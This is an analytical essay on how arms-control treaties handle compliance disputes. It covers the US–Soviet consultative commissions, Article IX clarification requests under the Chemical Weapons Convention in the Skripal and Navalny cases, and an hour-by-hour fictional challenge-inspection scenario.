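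Better relations between the two countries partly explain the outcome. Gorbachev wanted to conclude START, and American officials told the Soviet side that they would struggle to finish it or win the Senate's approval while the radar stood. But relations had already improved by December 1987, when the two governments signed the INF Treaty, and the radar stood for almost two more years. The decisive pressure seems to have come from the American refusal to accept any lesser remedy at a time when Gorbachev needed START.

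The United States was not especially committed to the ABM Treaty, even while defending it. In 1988 it instructed its delegates to reject any wording that suggested the treaty was working effectively or that mutual vulnerability, its central idea, was a lasting basis for security. They were to avoid technical discussion and ask the Soviet side for little beyond what it would do to correct its violations. They were also to argue against holding the commission's second session that year, although the founding memorandum required two. The Soviet Union had also resisted meeting, refusing a special session in 1983.

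### The charge that the commission tolerated violations

By the mid-1980s several American officials and conservative writers thought the commission did more harm than good. In 1985 Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, called it "an Orwellian memory hole" into which American concerns disappeared. His assistant Richard Perle told the Los Angeles Times for *Soviet Radar Site* that the commission was a technical forum for ambiguities, whereas "the problem is violations". The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* argued that refusing to acknowledge violations did not help the country, and urged the administration to document and publicise them.

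The cases from the 1970s give this criticism some support. The Soviet Union could track missiles with an anti-aircraft radar, stop when asked and keep whatever it had learned. It could build a radar on Kamchatka first and have the site recognised as a test range afterwards. In neither case did it have to admit a violation or face a penalty. A government that expected this treatment might well conclude that it could try a doubtful activity and stop if anyone objected.

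But the Americans did not think the Soviet Union had gained anything of military importance in either case, and they obtained what they had asked for. Public accusation, the method the critics preferred, was no faster. The United States first asked about the launch-control silos in private and closed the question less than four years later. The Krasnoyarsk dispute took six years, most of them after the public accusation.

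*Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a 1986 Los Angeles Times article by a former arms control official, blamed the hard-liners themselves for the commission's failure. According to the article, Weinberger had ordered Ellis to use the commission solely to accuse the Soviet Union and forbidden him to explore questionable practices with his counterpart. The writer was a committed supporter of arms control and offers no document proving the order, but the instructions for the 1988 review closely resemble the order the article describes. The article goes too far in saying that resolution "came to a halt" under Reagan. In June 1985 the two governments reached a common understanding about operating air defences and missile defences at the same time, which the United States had complained about for years. The understanding applied only when missiles were in flight, and in 1988 the United States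 was still raising the cases it left out.

Perle's distinction between ambiguities and violations is also hard to apply, because a government often cannot know which it has found when it first asks a question. The Krasnoyarsk radar was the violation it appeared to be, but the silos that looked like a violation in 1973 turned out to be legal.

### A red box and a cruise missile

Each later treaty had its own commission. START's was the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which settled the case of the RS-24 with a red-painted box. Russia had a strong reason to put several warheads on the Topol-M. It was the only long-range land-based missile Russia was producing, and it carried one warhead. Russia's older multiple-warhead missiles were reaching the end of their service lives, so without the RS-24, its force of land-based warheads would have shrunk sharply.

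START normally required a new type of missile to have "functionally-related observable differences", meaning visible differences connected with how the missile worked. The RS-24 had none, so in December 2007 the delegates settled for the red box and a distinctive marking on the launcher, which let inspectors count the two missiles separately. Podvig and Woolf think one could call the breach militarily significant, since it allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed.

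If a commission's purpose is to keep a treaty working, this was a success, because inspections continued and START remained in force until it expired in 2009. A critic like Weinberger would have said that the commission had only marked the violation in red instead of correcting it. The commission made the new missiles easy to count, but it did not restore compliance or, as far as the record shows, obtain anything from Russia in return.

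The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission did not resolve the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. The United States raised its concern through diplomatic channels in 2013, and President Obama wrote to President Putin about it in 2014, but the commission first met on the subject only in late 2016. By then Russia had been denying a public accusation for two years and had complaints of its own. It objected to armed drones and to the missiles that the United States used as targets in missile-defence tests. It also objected to American land-based launchers for defensive interceptors, because the US Navy fired cruise missiles from the same type of launcher at sea.

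The American charge was difficult to prove without revealing intelligence. The United States agreed that Russia had never tested the 9M729 beyond 500 kilometres from the mobile launcher that carried it. Its case rested on earlier tests from a fixed launcher, in which it believed the same missile had flown a forbidden distance. The treaty allowed such tests for missiles that would later be launched from ships or aircraft, and Russia apparently answered that the missile in the long-range tests was a different one. The dispute was therefore over whether the two sets of tests had involved the same missile. Podvig and Woolf believe the United States had convincing evidence that they did. It shared that evidence with some NATO allies, but never with Russia or the public.

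Diplomacy also stalled because the Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit the violation, even as an inadvertent one, before the two sides discussed a remedy. Russia would not admit to a violation that it said nobody had properly described. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later. Krepon speculates that the Russian General Staff used a thin cover story to recover what Gorbachev had given away in 1987, and he sees a parallel with Krasnoyarsk. If he is right, no amount of consultation could have saved the treaty.

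### How much political commitment explains

Podvig and Woolf conclude that the main factor in all three disputes was whether the governments were committed to arms control as a way of dealing with their security problems. Krasnoyarsk before 1989 is good evidence for this. American satellites could clearly see the radar and both sides understood the complaint, but the Soviet leadership would not dismantle it, whatever was said in the Commission, until it wanted START enough.

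The INF case is weaker evidence, because the two governments lacked both commitment and an agreed account of the facts. Russia had expressed reservations about the treaty and the Trump administration distrusted arms control generally, but the United States had also withheld details needed for a technical discussion. This case alone does not show whether disclosure in 2013 would have changed the result. Besides politics and the slow disclosure, Podvig and Woolf blame the treaty's vague definition of a cruise missile's range.

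Goodwill was not enough to settle the SS-19 dispute. In 1975 both governments were negotiating a new agreement and regularly dealing with compliance questions, but the commission could not agree on what counted as a heavy missile because the treaty did not define the term. The negotiators had to write a definition. Commitment to resolving a dispute also does not guarantee compliance. It led to the removal of the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the RS-24 dispute ended with the missile still in service.

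Political commitment also determines whether a commission meets. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range American and Russian weapons, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission. Russia called off a session due to open in Cairo in late November 2022, as relations collapsed over the war in Ukraine. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026, and the commission ended with it.

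## Formal requests for clarification under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The US–Soviet commissions could spend years on one question because no rule set a deadline for answering. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers the treaty. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, work under a Director-General and are supervised by the 41-member Executive Council. The Council answers to the Conference, in which all 193 members have a seat. The first seven paragraphs of Article IX set out how one member can question another, directly or through these bodies.

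### Asking another state directly

Paragraph 1 of Article IX obliges members to consult and cooperate on any matter concerning the treaty but sets no procedure. Paragraph 2 only encourages members to settle doubts among themselves first, but a state asked for clarification "shall" reply as soon as possible and within ten days of the request. As in the Standing Consultative Commission, the question need not allege a violation and can concern a matter "which may be considered ambiguous". The two states may also arrange a visit or any other procedure they both accept.

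A reply must contain "information sufficient to answer the doubt or concern" and an explanation of how that information resolves the matter. Neither a bare denial nor documents without an explanation meet this requirement. Arms Control Law's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018) adds that members expect some information beyond what the replying state's declarations or routine inspections already provide, although this expectation is not written in the treaty.

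### Going through the Executive Council

Under paragraph 3, a state may ask the Executive Council for help, either because it is dissatisfied with the reply or as a first step. The Council must provide any relevant information it has. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* notes that the treaty's confidentiality rules still apply to that information.

Under paragraph 4, a state may ask the Council to obtain clarification from another state. The Council must forward the request through the Director-General within 24 hours. The other state then has ten days to reply, and the Council must pass the reply on within another 24 hours. After about twelve days, the requesting state has either an answer or proof that the other state did not reply.

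If the answer seems inadequate, the requesting state can have the Council ask again. From this point the Council has more discretion, and it "may" ask the Director-General to appoint a group of experts to examine the available information and write a factual report. The experts have no deadline, but according to the American analysis, their report would have to arrive within sixty days to be useful, because after that the dispute can go to the Conference. They can use earlier inspection reports but, according to Arms Control Law, cannot start an inspection themselves. A state that is still dissatisfied can request a special session of the Council, which the states involved may attend even if they have no seat on it. The Council must consider the matter there and may recommend any measure it thinks appropriate.

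The Council needs the votes of two thirds of all its members (28 of 41) to adopt a recommendation, as for any matter of substance, so 14 governments can block one by voting against it or abstaining. Article IX bars the requesting and inspected states from voting on whether to stop a challenge inspection but has no such rule for clarification requests. A suspected state that sits on the Council can therefore vote on how the Council handles the request.

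Under paragraph 5, a suspected state can itself ask the Council to clear up a doubt about its conduct. Paragraph 6 requires the Council to inform all members of any clarification request. Under paragraph 7, a state can request a special session of the Conference if its doubt remains sixty days after it went to the Council, or sooner if it considers the matter urgent. The session needs the support of one third of the members, currently 65 states. The Conference must then consider the matter and, like the Council, may recommend measures.

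None of these steps is a precondition for a challenge inspection. According to Arms Control Law, a state can use the procedures separately, in succession or at the same time.

Article IX does not say who decides whether an answer was sufficient, so two states can each claim to have met the standard. Under paragraph 4, the requesting state can go on to the next step if it "deems" the clarification inadequate, but its opinion does not bind anyone else. The American analysis also reads the Council's general powers narrowly, concluding that the Council should address concerns about compliance but not decide whether a state has complied.

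### Salisbury, 2018

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer in Salisbury, England. McLeish's *The Skripal case* records that the same chemical later killed Dawn Sturgess in nearby Amesbury. British scientists identified it as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents first made in the Soviet Union. On 12 March the Foreign Secretary, Boris Johnson, summoned the Russian ambassador and asked for an explanation.

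Britain and Russia first argued over whether Britain had made a proper request under Article IX. According to Arms Control Law, the British announcement strongly suggested that it had. Russia called it an ultimatum. In a statement to the Executive Council that the OPCW published, the Russian delegation told Britain to use paragraph 2, under which an answer could take up to ten days. The British statement of 14 March, *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 87th Executive Council session*, replied that Britain had asked for clarification and received none, and that Article IX did not stop the victim of a chemical attack from seeking a rapid response.

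Both sides had a point. A state must answer "as soon as possible", so Britain could press for a quick reply, but the ten-day deadline did not expire until 22 March. By 19 March Britain had already formally accused Russia and expelled 23 diplomats, which helped Russia turn a discussion of the poisoning into one about procedure. The objection no longer applied once the deadline had passed. On 4 April, in another statement published by the OPCW, Britain reported that it still had no substantive response after more than three weeks.

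Late on 13 April Russia sent Britain its own list of questions under Article IX and asked for answers by 17 April. This allowed four days, although Russia had insisted on ten in March. According to the Russian state news agency TASS, the British envoy, Peter Wilson, said that Britain would reply within ten days and share its reply with all members. In November 2021 his Russian counterpart, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that Britain was still reluctant to fulfil the request and had left more than 80 Russian notes without a substantive answer.

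The clearest finding in the case came from a separate procedure, under which any member may ask the Secretariat for technical help in identifying a chemical. Britain made such a request, and OPCW staff collected their own samples and sent them to independent laboratories. Britain told the Council in its statement of 18 April, *OPCW Executive Council meeting*, that the resulting report had verified its identification of the agent.

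### Navalny, 2020–2021

Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition politician, fell ill on a flight from Tomsk on 20 August 2020. Doctors in Omsk treated him for two days before a medical flight took him to Berlin. German experts identified a nerve agent from the Novichok group (Quinn, 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). An OPCW team then collected samples at Germany's request, and its own laboratory and two others, in France and Sweden, confirmed the finding.

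Russia was the first to invoke Article IX. In September 2020 it asked Germany for all the information it had about the Navalny case, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*. Germany replied on 2 October, and Russia found the answer unsatisfactory. It later complained that France and Sweden had not answered its requests and called this a direct violation of the treaty.

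A year passed before other governments questioned Russia under the same paragraph. Bulgaria explained why in a statement for 45 states that the OPCW (2021) published. The team that went to Germany had confirmed the chemical, but nobody had authorised it to establish who administered the poison, how, or where it came from. On 5 October 2021 Britain submitted four questions on behalf of the 45. Meier and Kelle (2021), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarise them:

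- What had Russia done about the poisoning in light of its obligations under the treaty?
- What results and conclusions had any investigation reached?
- What further steps would Russia take?
- What had become of its planned cooperation with the OPCW?

The last question concerned a visit that Russia had proposed in October 2020, in which OPCW experts would study the samples with Russian specialists. Russia and the Secretariat never agreed on terms. Russia wanted a joint examination at a laboratory in St Petersburg, while the Secretariat wanted to follow what the 45 states called its standard arrangements. Russia replied that no standard arrangements existed.

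The 45 states based their questions on Article VII, which requires members to put the treaty into their own law and enforce it, and did not ask whether the Russian state had poisoned Navalny. Russia could have answered by opening a criminal investigation, without admitting anything about its own agents. Meier and Kelle see this as a face-saving offer to Russia. The United States made the offer less convincing by declaring, while supporting the request, that Russian agents had carried out the attack.

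Russia replied after two days with a 235-page file. According to Meier and Kelle, it contained official correspondence, some of it previously confidential, as well as news articles and parliamentary questions from the far-right party Alternative for Germany. The covering note, reproduced in OPCW's *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021), demanded answers from other governments by 16 October. Russia wanted the formula of the chemical and the name of the person who had accompanied Navalny to Berlin. It also asked about Maria Pevchikh, a colleague of Navalny's who said she had brought a water bottle from his hotel room to Germany.

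Russia also demanded that the Secretariat provide video of OPCW staff taking Navalny's samples and make sure that Germany, France and Sweden answered. But paragraph 2 makes member states responsible for replying, and the first seven paragraphs don't require the Secretariat to enforce that duty.

Britain, France, Germany and Sweden replied on 18 October. Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021) reports that Germany said it had given "fully sufficient information" about the chemical and that Russia had all it needed to begin an investigation. Sweden referred the question about the formula to Germany. France agreed with the German findings and refused a separate request for legal assistance, saying it was above all Russia's job to investigate. Quinn adds that Germany said the traces on the bottle were identical to those in Navalny's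 samples, and that Britain pointed to press reports describing Pevchikh's work for his anti-corruption organisation.

Russia accepted that the replies were on time but dismissed them as "bereft of substance" in an assessment that the OPCW circulated in November. Its strongest objection concerned the formula. According to the assessment, Germany had referred Russia to the published OPCW report, from which the formula had been removed at Germany's insistence. The report therefore did not answer Russia's question, though a government may have good reason to keep a nerve agent's formula secret.

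The assessment's claim that the OPCW report never mentioned a Novichok was weaker. The report described a nerve agent similar in structure to two groups of chemicals that members had added to the treaty's lists in 2019. The substance itself was not listed, but the ban still applied because the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose.

On 15 November, Russia quoted the words "information sufficient" against the four governments in a further note, reproduced in OPCW's *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Ninth Session* (2021). Two weeks later, Britain applied the same standard to Russia, telling the Conference that Russia had made no attempt to answer the four questions (OPCW, *Statement by the Delegation of the United Kingdom*, 2021). Bulgaria now spoke for 55 states, up from 45 but still ten short of the number needed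 to call a special session of the Conference.

### What a denial is worth

The Navalny exchange did not produce an agreed account of the poisoning. Quinn concludes that the two sides disagreed on the basic facts, and Meier and Kelle think that Russia was using the procedure to protect itself. Still, Russia had committed itself to claims that others could check, including that the doctors in Omsk had found no trace of any poison.

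Maire (2022), in *Poisoning of Alexei Navalny*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, describes evidence that is hard to reconcile with this claim. Nerve agents work by blocking an enzyme called cholinesterase. In November 2020 Navalny's lawyers photographed his medical records in the Omsk hospital archive. One result, from a Moscow laboratory, showed his cholinesterase at 0.47, against a normal range of 4.62 to 11.50. The copy the hospital sent a month later reportedly omitted this result. The account comes from an article on Navalny's website, and a low reading does not identify a particular poison. But three Russian doctors consulted by the lawyers thought the records were enough to diagnose poisoning by an organophosphate, the class of chemicals that includes nerve agents.

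The formal exchange under Article IX contributed little to this evidence, because the lawyers obtained it themselves and the Omsk doctors had publicly denied the poisoning long before. The exchange did turn the doctors' denial into the Russian government's written position, which made it harder to withdraw.

The procedure also put very little burden on Russia. A state that receives four questions can send back a longer list, and its opponents then have ten days to answer. The paragraphs on clarification lack the kind of rule against abuse that covers inspection requests, although the Council could act under its general power to consider abuse of treaty rights.

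That general power also covers doubts about compliance. The Council can ask a state to correct the situation by a set date and, if the state fails to do so, recommend that the Conference suspend that state's rights under the treaty. Meier and Kelle mention that members had suspended Syria's voting rights for failing to comply with the OPCW's requests for clarification. A refusal can therefore have consequences if enough governments want it to, but they would have to judge the answer themselves, since Article IX does not supply a judgment.

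### Ten days instead of four years

In the Navalny exchange, both sides set out their positions in writing within thirteen days, whereas the Standing Consultative Commission spent almost four years on the Soviet launch-control silos. But the Convention's ten-day deadline governs only when an answer arrives. Ten days is too short for the kind of intelligence work that eventually confirmed the Soviet answer about the silos, although a state can keep gathering evidence after it receives a reply.

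A deadline is more useful against silence. A government could stay silent in the commission without breaking any rule, but under Article IX a state that says nothing for ten days is in breach, and the requesting state can point to this without proving anything about chemical weapons. Russia used the rule this way against France and Sweden.

The two procedures also differ in who can read the answers. Article IX does not require states to make a direct question public, and the Council can inform other members only of requests it knows about. But in 2021 both sides chose to publish, which neither could have done alone under the commission's privacy rule. The 45 states asked the Secretariat to send their questions to all members, and Britain later had its notes sent to the General Assembly and the Security Council with the United Nations' *Letter dated 18 November 2021 from the Permanent Representative*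 (2021). Russia released correspondence that other governments had thought confidential.

This record lets governments outside the dispute compare the questions with the answers, which they could not do with the commission's minutes. But it gives the parties less reason to be candid. A government that expects its reply to be published alongside its opponents' comments is less likely to make an admission like the Soviet Union's in 1976, when it privately acknowledged that it had not dismantled launchers on time.

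Publicity is probably not the main reason for the deadlock. The Soviet Union could repair its breach by finishing the dismantling of its launchers, but a poisoning cannot be undone, and a guilty government that answered truthfully would have been confessing to attempted murder. German, French and Swedish officials had also corresponded with Russia in confidence before October 2021 without settling the matter.

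## A chemical weapons challenge inspection, hour by hour

A government that does not believe another state's reply can request a challenge inspection. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the suspected state must let inspectors into any place on its territory or under its control, although it may limit what they see. Paragraphs 8 to 25 of the article set out each side's rights and duties. Part X of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* adds a timetable, most of it in hours.

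No state had used these rules by May 2002, when 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington to work through a fictional case. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, published the scenario, which a US Defense Department official wrote, and a summary of the discussion. The suspected country is the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon, or D.I.R.E., whose revolutionary government has nationalised a chemical works that an American company built in 1954. The Chamberlain Facility covers about 700 acres and makes farm chemicals and light machinery. D.I.R.E. has not declared any of its plants to the OPCW, and the United States suspects that it is making chemical weapons there. The case runs as follows:

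| Date and time (2002) | Hours from arrival | Event | Treaty limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July, 7:45 | −33¼ | The United States delivers its request | None |
| 1 July, 19:45 | −21¼ | The Council's time to stop the inspection runs out | 12 hours after the Council receives the request |
| 2 July, 4:00 | −13 | The Director-General notifies D.I.R.E. | At least 12 hours before planned arrival |
| 2 July, 17:00 | 0 | Four inspectors land | None |
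| 3 July, 5:00 | 12 | D.I.R.E. must be recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
| 3 July, 9:00 | 16 | D.I.R.E. proposes a larger perimeter | 24 hours after arrival |
| 3 July, 21:00 | 28 | The two sides agree on a perimeter | 24 hours after arrival |
| 4 July, 2:00 | 33 | The full team reaches the site | 36 hours after arrival |
| 7 July, 5:00 | 108 | The inspectors enter | 108 hours after arrival |
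| 10 July, 17:00 | 192 | The inspection ends | 84 hours after entry |
| 30 July | | Draft final report due | 20 days after the end |
| 9 August | | Final report due | 30 days after the end |

### The request

A request must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry (the airport or port where the team will arrive) and the observer whom the requesting state wants to send. It must also give the size and type of the site, describe the suspected violation, list the treaty provisions concerned and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion.

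The request does not yet have to give the location, as long as the requesting state supplies it in time for the Director-General to pass it on at least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival. In the scenario, the American notice naming Chamberlain is timed 3:45 on 2 July, twenty hours after the request and a quarter of an hour before D.I.R.E. hears from the Director-General. Holding the name back preserves some surprise if the request leaks, which the workshop participants thought likely because it goes to every member of the Council. But a guilty government that hears of a request knows where its violation is and can start clearing up before anyone names the site.

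The American suspicion rests on three pieces of evidence. An American paediatrician who worked in D.I.R.E. says a chemical worker told her that a plant at Chamberlain was making "gas warfare agents". She can describe him but does not know his name. In an intercepted telephone call, two plant managers argue about shortages of chemicals, including an ingredient of nerve agents, for a defence ministry order. Infrared images show unusual activity at night.

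The Convention sets no standard of proof for a request, and the requesting state does not have to reveal its sources. Council members pass what they learn to their governments, so sensitive information is likely to leak. The Director-General's sample instructions to the team mention a report by an American citizen and photographs, but not the telephone call. Inspectors need more detail, because they cannot search a large site in a few days without knowing what to look for. The requesting state can give them this detail in confidence through its observer. As a result, the Council may have to judge a request on less evidence than the inspectors later receive.

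The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and checks that it contains the required items. If something is missing, he helps the requesting state supply it. He does not judge whether the suspicion is justified. Once the request is complete, the staff start preparing for the inspection without waiting for the Council.

A state can also ask beforehand whether the Secretariat could act at once. In 2002 the OPCW had about 200 inspectors but no separate fund for challenge inspections, so sending 30 people to Chamberlain would have meant cutting routine inspections. Money could be a bigger obstacle now. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior has warned that the organisation "may have to curtail core activities" because members, particularly the United States, pay their dues late.

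### The vote to stop an inspection

After receiving a request for a challenge inspection, the Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Under this "red-light" procedure, the inspection goes ahead unless at least three quarters of all Council members, or 31 of 41, vote against it.

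Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote, but blocking an inspection still takes 31 votes. If neither state is on the Council, 41 members can vote, and the inspection proceeds if at least 11 of them do not vote against it. If only one is on the Council, as the United States is in the Chamberlain case, ten are enough. If both are, 39 members can vote and nine are enough. An absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection proceed.

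The Convention's distribution of seats makes a Western request especially hard to stop. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, ten seats go to a group made up of Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other 31 go to Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Stopping the Chamberlain inspection without any Western votes would require all 31 of those members to vote against it, with Japan, Poland and South Korea joining Cuba, Iran and Russia. If D.I.R.E. held one of the 31 seats, it could not vote, and the other 30 votes would be one too few.

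A state from a smaller regional group has fewer natural allies. Eastern Europe has five seats, so if one of its members requested an inspection of a Council member outside the region, the other four would need five more governments to join them in not voting to block it.

Under a green-light vote, the requesting state would have to win the Council's approval for an inspection. If that took the usual 28 votes, 12 reluctant members could block the inspection when both parties are excluded. Members who did not vote would in effect count against it. This matters when time is short. In the Chamberlain scenario, the Council chairman calls a meeting for 13:00, less than seven hours before the deadline. The workshop participants noted that many representatives worked in Brussels rather than The Hague and might not get instructions from their governments in time. Under the existing rule, the inspection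 goes ahead if the Council fails to meet.

The participants thought a vote to stop an inspection was extremely unlikely, though not impossible. But nine friendly or indifferent governments can also let a bad request through, which leaves much of the protection against abuse to the review afterwards.

### From the airport to the site

The Secretariat has no aircraft and found that commercial flights were usually the quickest and cheapest way to travel. Seats to D.I.R.E. are scarce, so four inspectors and the American observer fly on 2 July. The other 26 inspectors and about six tonnes of equipment follow on 3 July. Officials from D.I.R.E. meet the first group, record its arrival as 17:00 and take it to a guarded hotel. The lift operator, who wears a government badge, does not let the observer and the inspectors visit each other's rooms.

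The remaining deadlines before entry run from the moment the first inspectors arrive, so sending a small group ahead makes those deadlines fall sooner. If all 30 inspectors had come on the last flight, D.I.R.E. would have had almost 26 more hours before it had to let them in.

That evening the team leader gives the host the mandate, which contains the Director-General's instructions, and the requested perimeter. This perimeter is a line around the area the requesting state wants inspected. It must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. A host that cannot accept it has 24 hours to propose another. The alternative must enclose the whole requested perimeter and should normally stay close to it.

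D.I.R.E. proposes a larger perimeter, which runs along the far side of a railway, a highway and a river. The Secretariat accepts it within an hour but moves the line to the near bank of the river. A host may have ordinary reasons for such a change, such as a faxed map that does not show which side of a road the line follows. The host may also want to keep inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait outside, or to enlarge the area they must search, which makes their job harder if they do not know which buildings matter. But arguing for a tighter line takes time, so the team leader has to decide whether the delay or the extra ground would hinder the inspection more.

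D.I.R.E. then refuses to let the four inspectors leave for the site until the rest of the team has landed and officials have examined the equipment. It agrees to the perimeter only at 21:00 on 3 July, 28 hours after the first arrival. The Convention limits talks at the point of entry to 24 hours, after which the host should take the team to the perimeter the host has proposed and continue talking there. The drive takes five hours, so the team reaches the site 33 hours after the first arrival, still within the overall limit of 36.

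If the two sides had still disagreed, they could have negotiated at the site for up to 72 hours, after which the host's perimeter would have become final. Those 72 hours and the 36 allowed for reaching the site add up to 108, the Convention's deadline for letting inspectors in. A host therefore cannot delay entry past that deadline by refusing to agree on a perimeter.

The wait is much shorter at declared sites than at undeclared ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for American companies, calculates the maximum times. Inspectors must be inside a declared site within 27 hours of arrival, or 39 hours if they accept a different perimeter proposed by the host. At an undeclared site, where a government would be more likely to hide a violation, the host can take up to 108 hours to let them in.

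A host may need some of that time to find out who owns a site, obtain a suitable map and protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. In the United States, if the owner of a private plant refuses access, officials have to seek a criminal warrant. If a site has several owners and all refuse, officials need a warrant for each owner.

The Convention requires access "as soon as possible", and within 108 hours at most. D.I.R.E.'s representative treats this limit as the time set for access and tells the team on 4 July that it can enter on 7 July. Tucker reports that the US Defense Department took a similar view, considering the 108 hours an absolute right, although others disputed this. The Convention's wording supports the others, since "as soon as possible" would add nothing if every host could take the full period.

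### What can leave while the inspectors wait

D.I.R.E. learns which site the inspectors want to see at 4:00 on 2 July, 121 hours before they enter. For the first 25 of those hours, nobody has to record what leaves Chamberlain. The host must then start tracking departing vehicles, using traffic logs, photographs, video or other records. Until the team arrives 21 hours later, those records are the only ones. The OPCW considers such self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility", according to the workshop summary. A host can remove doubts about the records by letting a few inspectors go ahead to watch the gates, but the Convention does not oblige it to.

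The inspectors take over exit monitoring at 2:00 on 4 July and spend the remaining 75 hours outside. They work in pairs at the gates, two of which need constant monitoring, and keep another post on a road bridge overlooking the riverside fence. They can log and photograph traffic, check the rest of the perimeter under escort and inspect departing vehicles, subject to managed access. Under their mandate, they are to ask for the cargo lists of departing military and commercial vehicles and negotiate to look inside.

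Inspectors can also take air, soil and wastewater samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. D.I.R.E.'s larger perimeter puts part of that band on the highway and the railway. A trace of a chemical found beside a public road would be harder to link to the factory.

The inspectors may not search people leaving the site, their private cars, or anyone or anything going in. Chamberlain has about 600 workers, most of them on a five-day week with two shifts a day. The workers go home on four working days between D.I.R.E. receiving the notice and the inspectors getting inside. Any of them could take a notebook, a computer disk or a small sample out of the site.

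Inspectors cannot always search every vehicle they are allowed to. In a trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a shift change, and the inspectors had to concentrate on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. This was sensible because a plant making chemical weapons in quantity would have trouble moving its stocks in family cars, but a laboratory that had made only a few grams could easily move them that way.

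The Convention forbids exit monitoring that unreasonably hampers the normal work of the site, and stopping several hundred employees to search them at each shift change could well do so. Even a complete search at the gates would not cover what happens inside. Staff can clean equipment, destroy papers or move things between buildings during the 75 hours, and a larger perimeter can give them more places to do so.

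The host also briefs the inspectors before they enter. In the scenario, the briefing runs from 3:00 to 5:00 on 4 July, starting an hour after they arrive. D.I.R.E. describes the history of the works, its roughly 50 structures and its working hours. It also mentions a waste-treatment plant that runs day and night, which might explain some of the night-time activity in the American images, though the inspectors would have to check this against records. Briefings can be useless. Those at American military sites during practice inspections were among the worst that the workshop participants knew of, because the hosts tended to reveal as little as possible.

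### Eighty-four hours inside

The inspectors enter at 5:00 on Sunday 7 July and have until 17:00 on Wednesday. The 84 hours run continuously, and the team gets more time only if the host agrees. The workshop participants expected each inspector to spend eight hours of every 24 inspecting, eight on reports and other support work, and eight resting. On that schedule, about ten of the 30 are inspecting at any moment, and the team must also keep guarding the gates. The inspectors cannot examine 50 structures closely, so the leader has to pick targets for the first day and revise the plan as findings come in.

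On Monday morning the team discovers that D.I.R.E. has told all the workers to stay at home, leaving only the manager of the complex. The mandate lets the inspectors interview staff, but now there is almost nobody to interview. Officials say, correctly, that the workers' absence gives the inspectors greater access and allows the host to seal every gate but one. Some buildings stay closed while officials look for the keys.

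On Tuesday the officials restrict access to a research laboratory. On Wednesday, the last day, they refuse to let the inspectors take samples from drums of what looks like chemical waste and offer them wastewater instead. This is late for chemical analysis, since the workshop participants advised taking samples at least 48 hours before the end of the inspection, which at Chamberlain means by 17:00 on Monday. Even if D.I.R.E. had agreed to the sampling on Wednesday, the team might have needed an extension or an outside laboratory to finish the work.

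The Secretariat estimated that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site during an inspection. Inspectors therefore have good reason to ask for the most important samples early, while there is still time to negotiate or look elsewhere after a refusal.

The team can also miss information because of language barriers. In a practice inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three quarters of what they heard. In 2002, the Secretariat had few interpreters with technical knowledge. It could not add outside linguists to a team without a lengthy approval process, although it could have documents translated elsewhere.

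The requesting state's observer follows the inspection but does not conduct it. He can recommend that the team look at something, but the team leader decides whether to do so. The team must keep him informed, and he can contact his embassy throughout. The host decides how much of the site he sees. If the inspectors find nothing, his presence helps the requesting state judge whether they did their job.

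### The reports and the Council's review

Within 72 hours of returning to its normal place of work, the team submits a preliminary report, which the Director-General passes to the Council and both states. The inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. It can ask the Secretariat to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons and can propose other changes, but the Secretariat decides whether to accept them. The final report is due within 30 days and goes to every member of the treaty. Detailed information about the suspected violation stays in an appendix that the Secretariat keeps in The Hague.

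At Chamberlain, the most informative part of the report may be the team's assessment of the access and cooperation it received. The inspectors saw something of every structure and took a few samples, which contained none of the chemicals on the Convention's two most restrictive lists. But they left with unresolved questions about the absent workers, the laboratory and the drums. Other governments need to know about these before they can decide how much weight to give the negative samples. Still, a refusal does not prove a violation, because innocent chemical companies also have secrets to protect.

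The Council reviews the report as soon as it arrives. It must address any concerns about whether a violation occurred, whether the request was within the scope of the treaty, and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. The requesting and inspected states may both take part in the review. If the Council thinks further action is necessary, it can use its general powers over compliance, and in particularly grave and urgent cases it must inform the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council.

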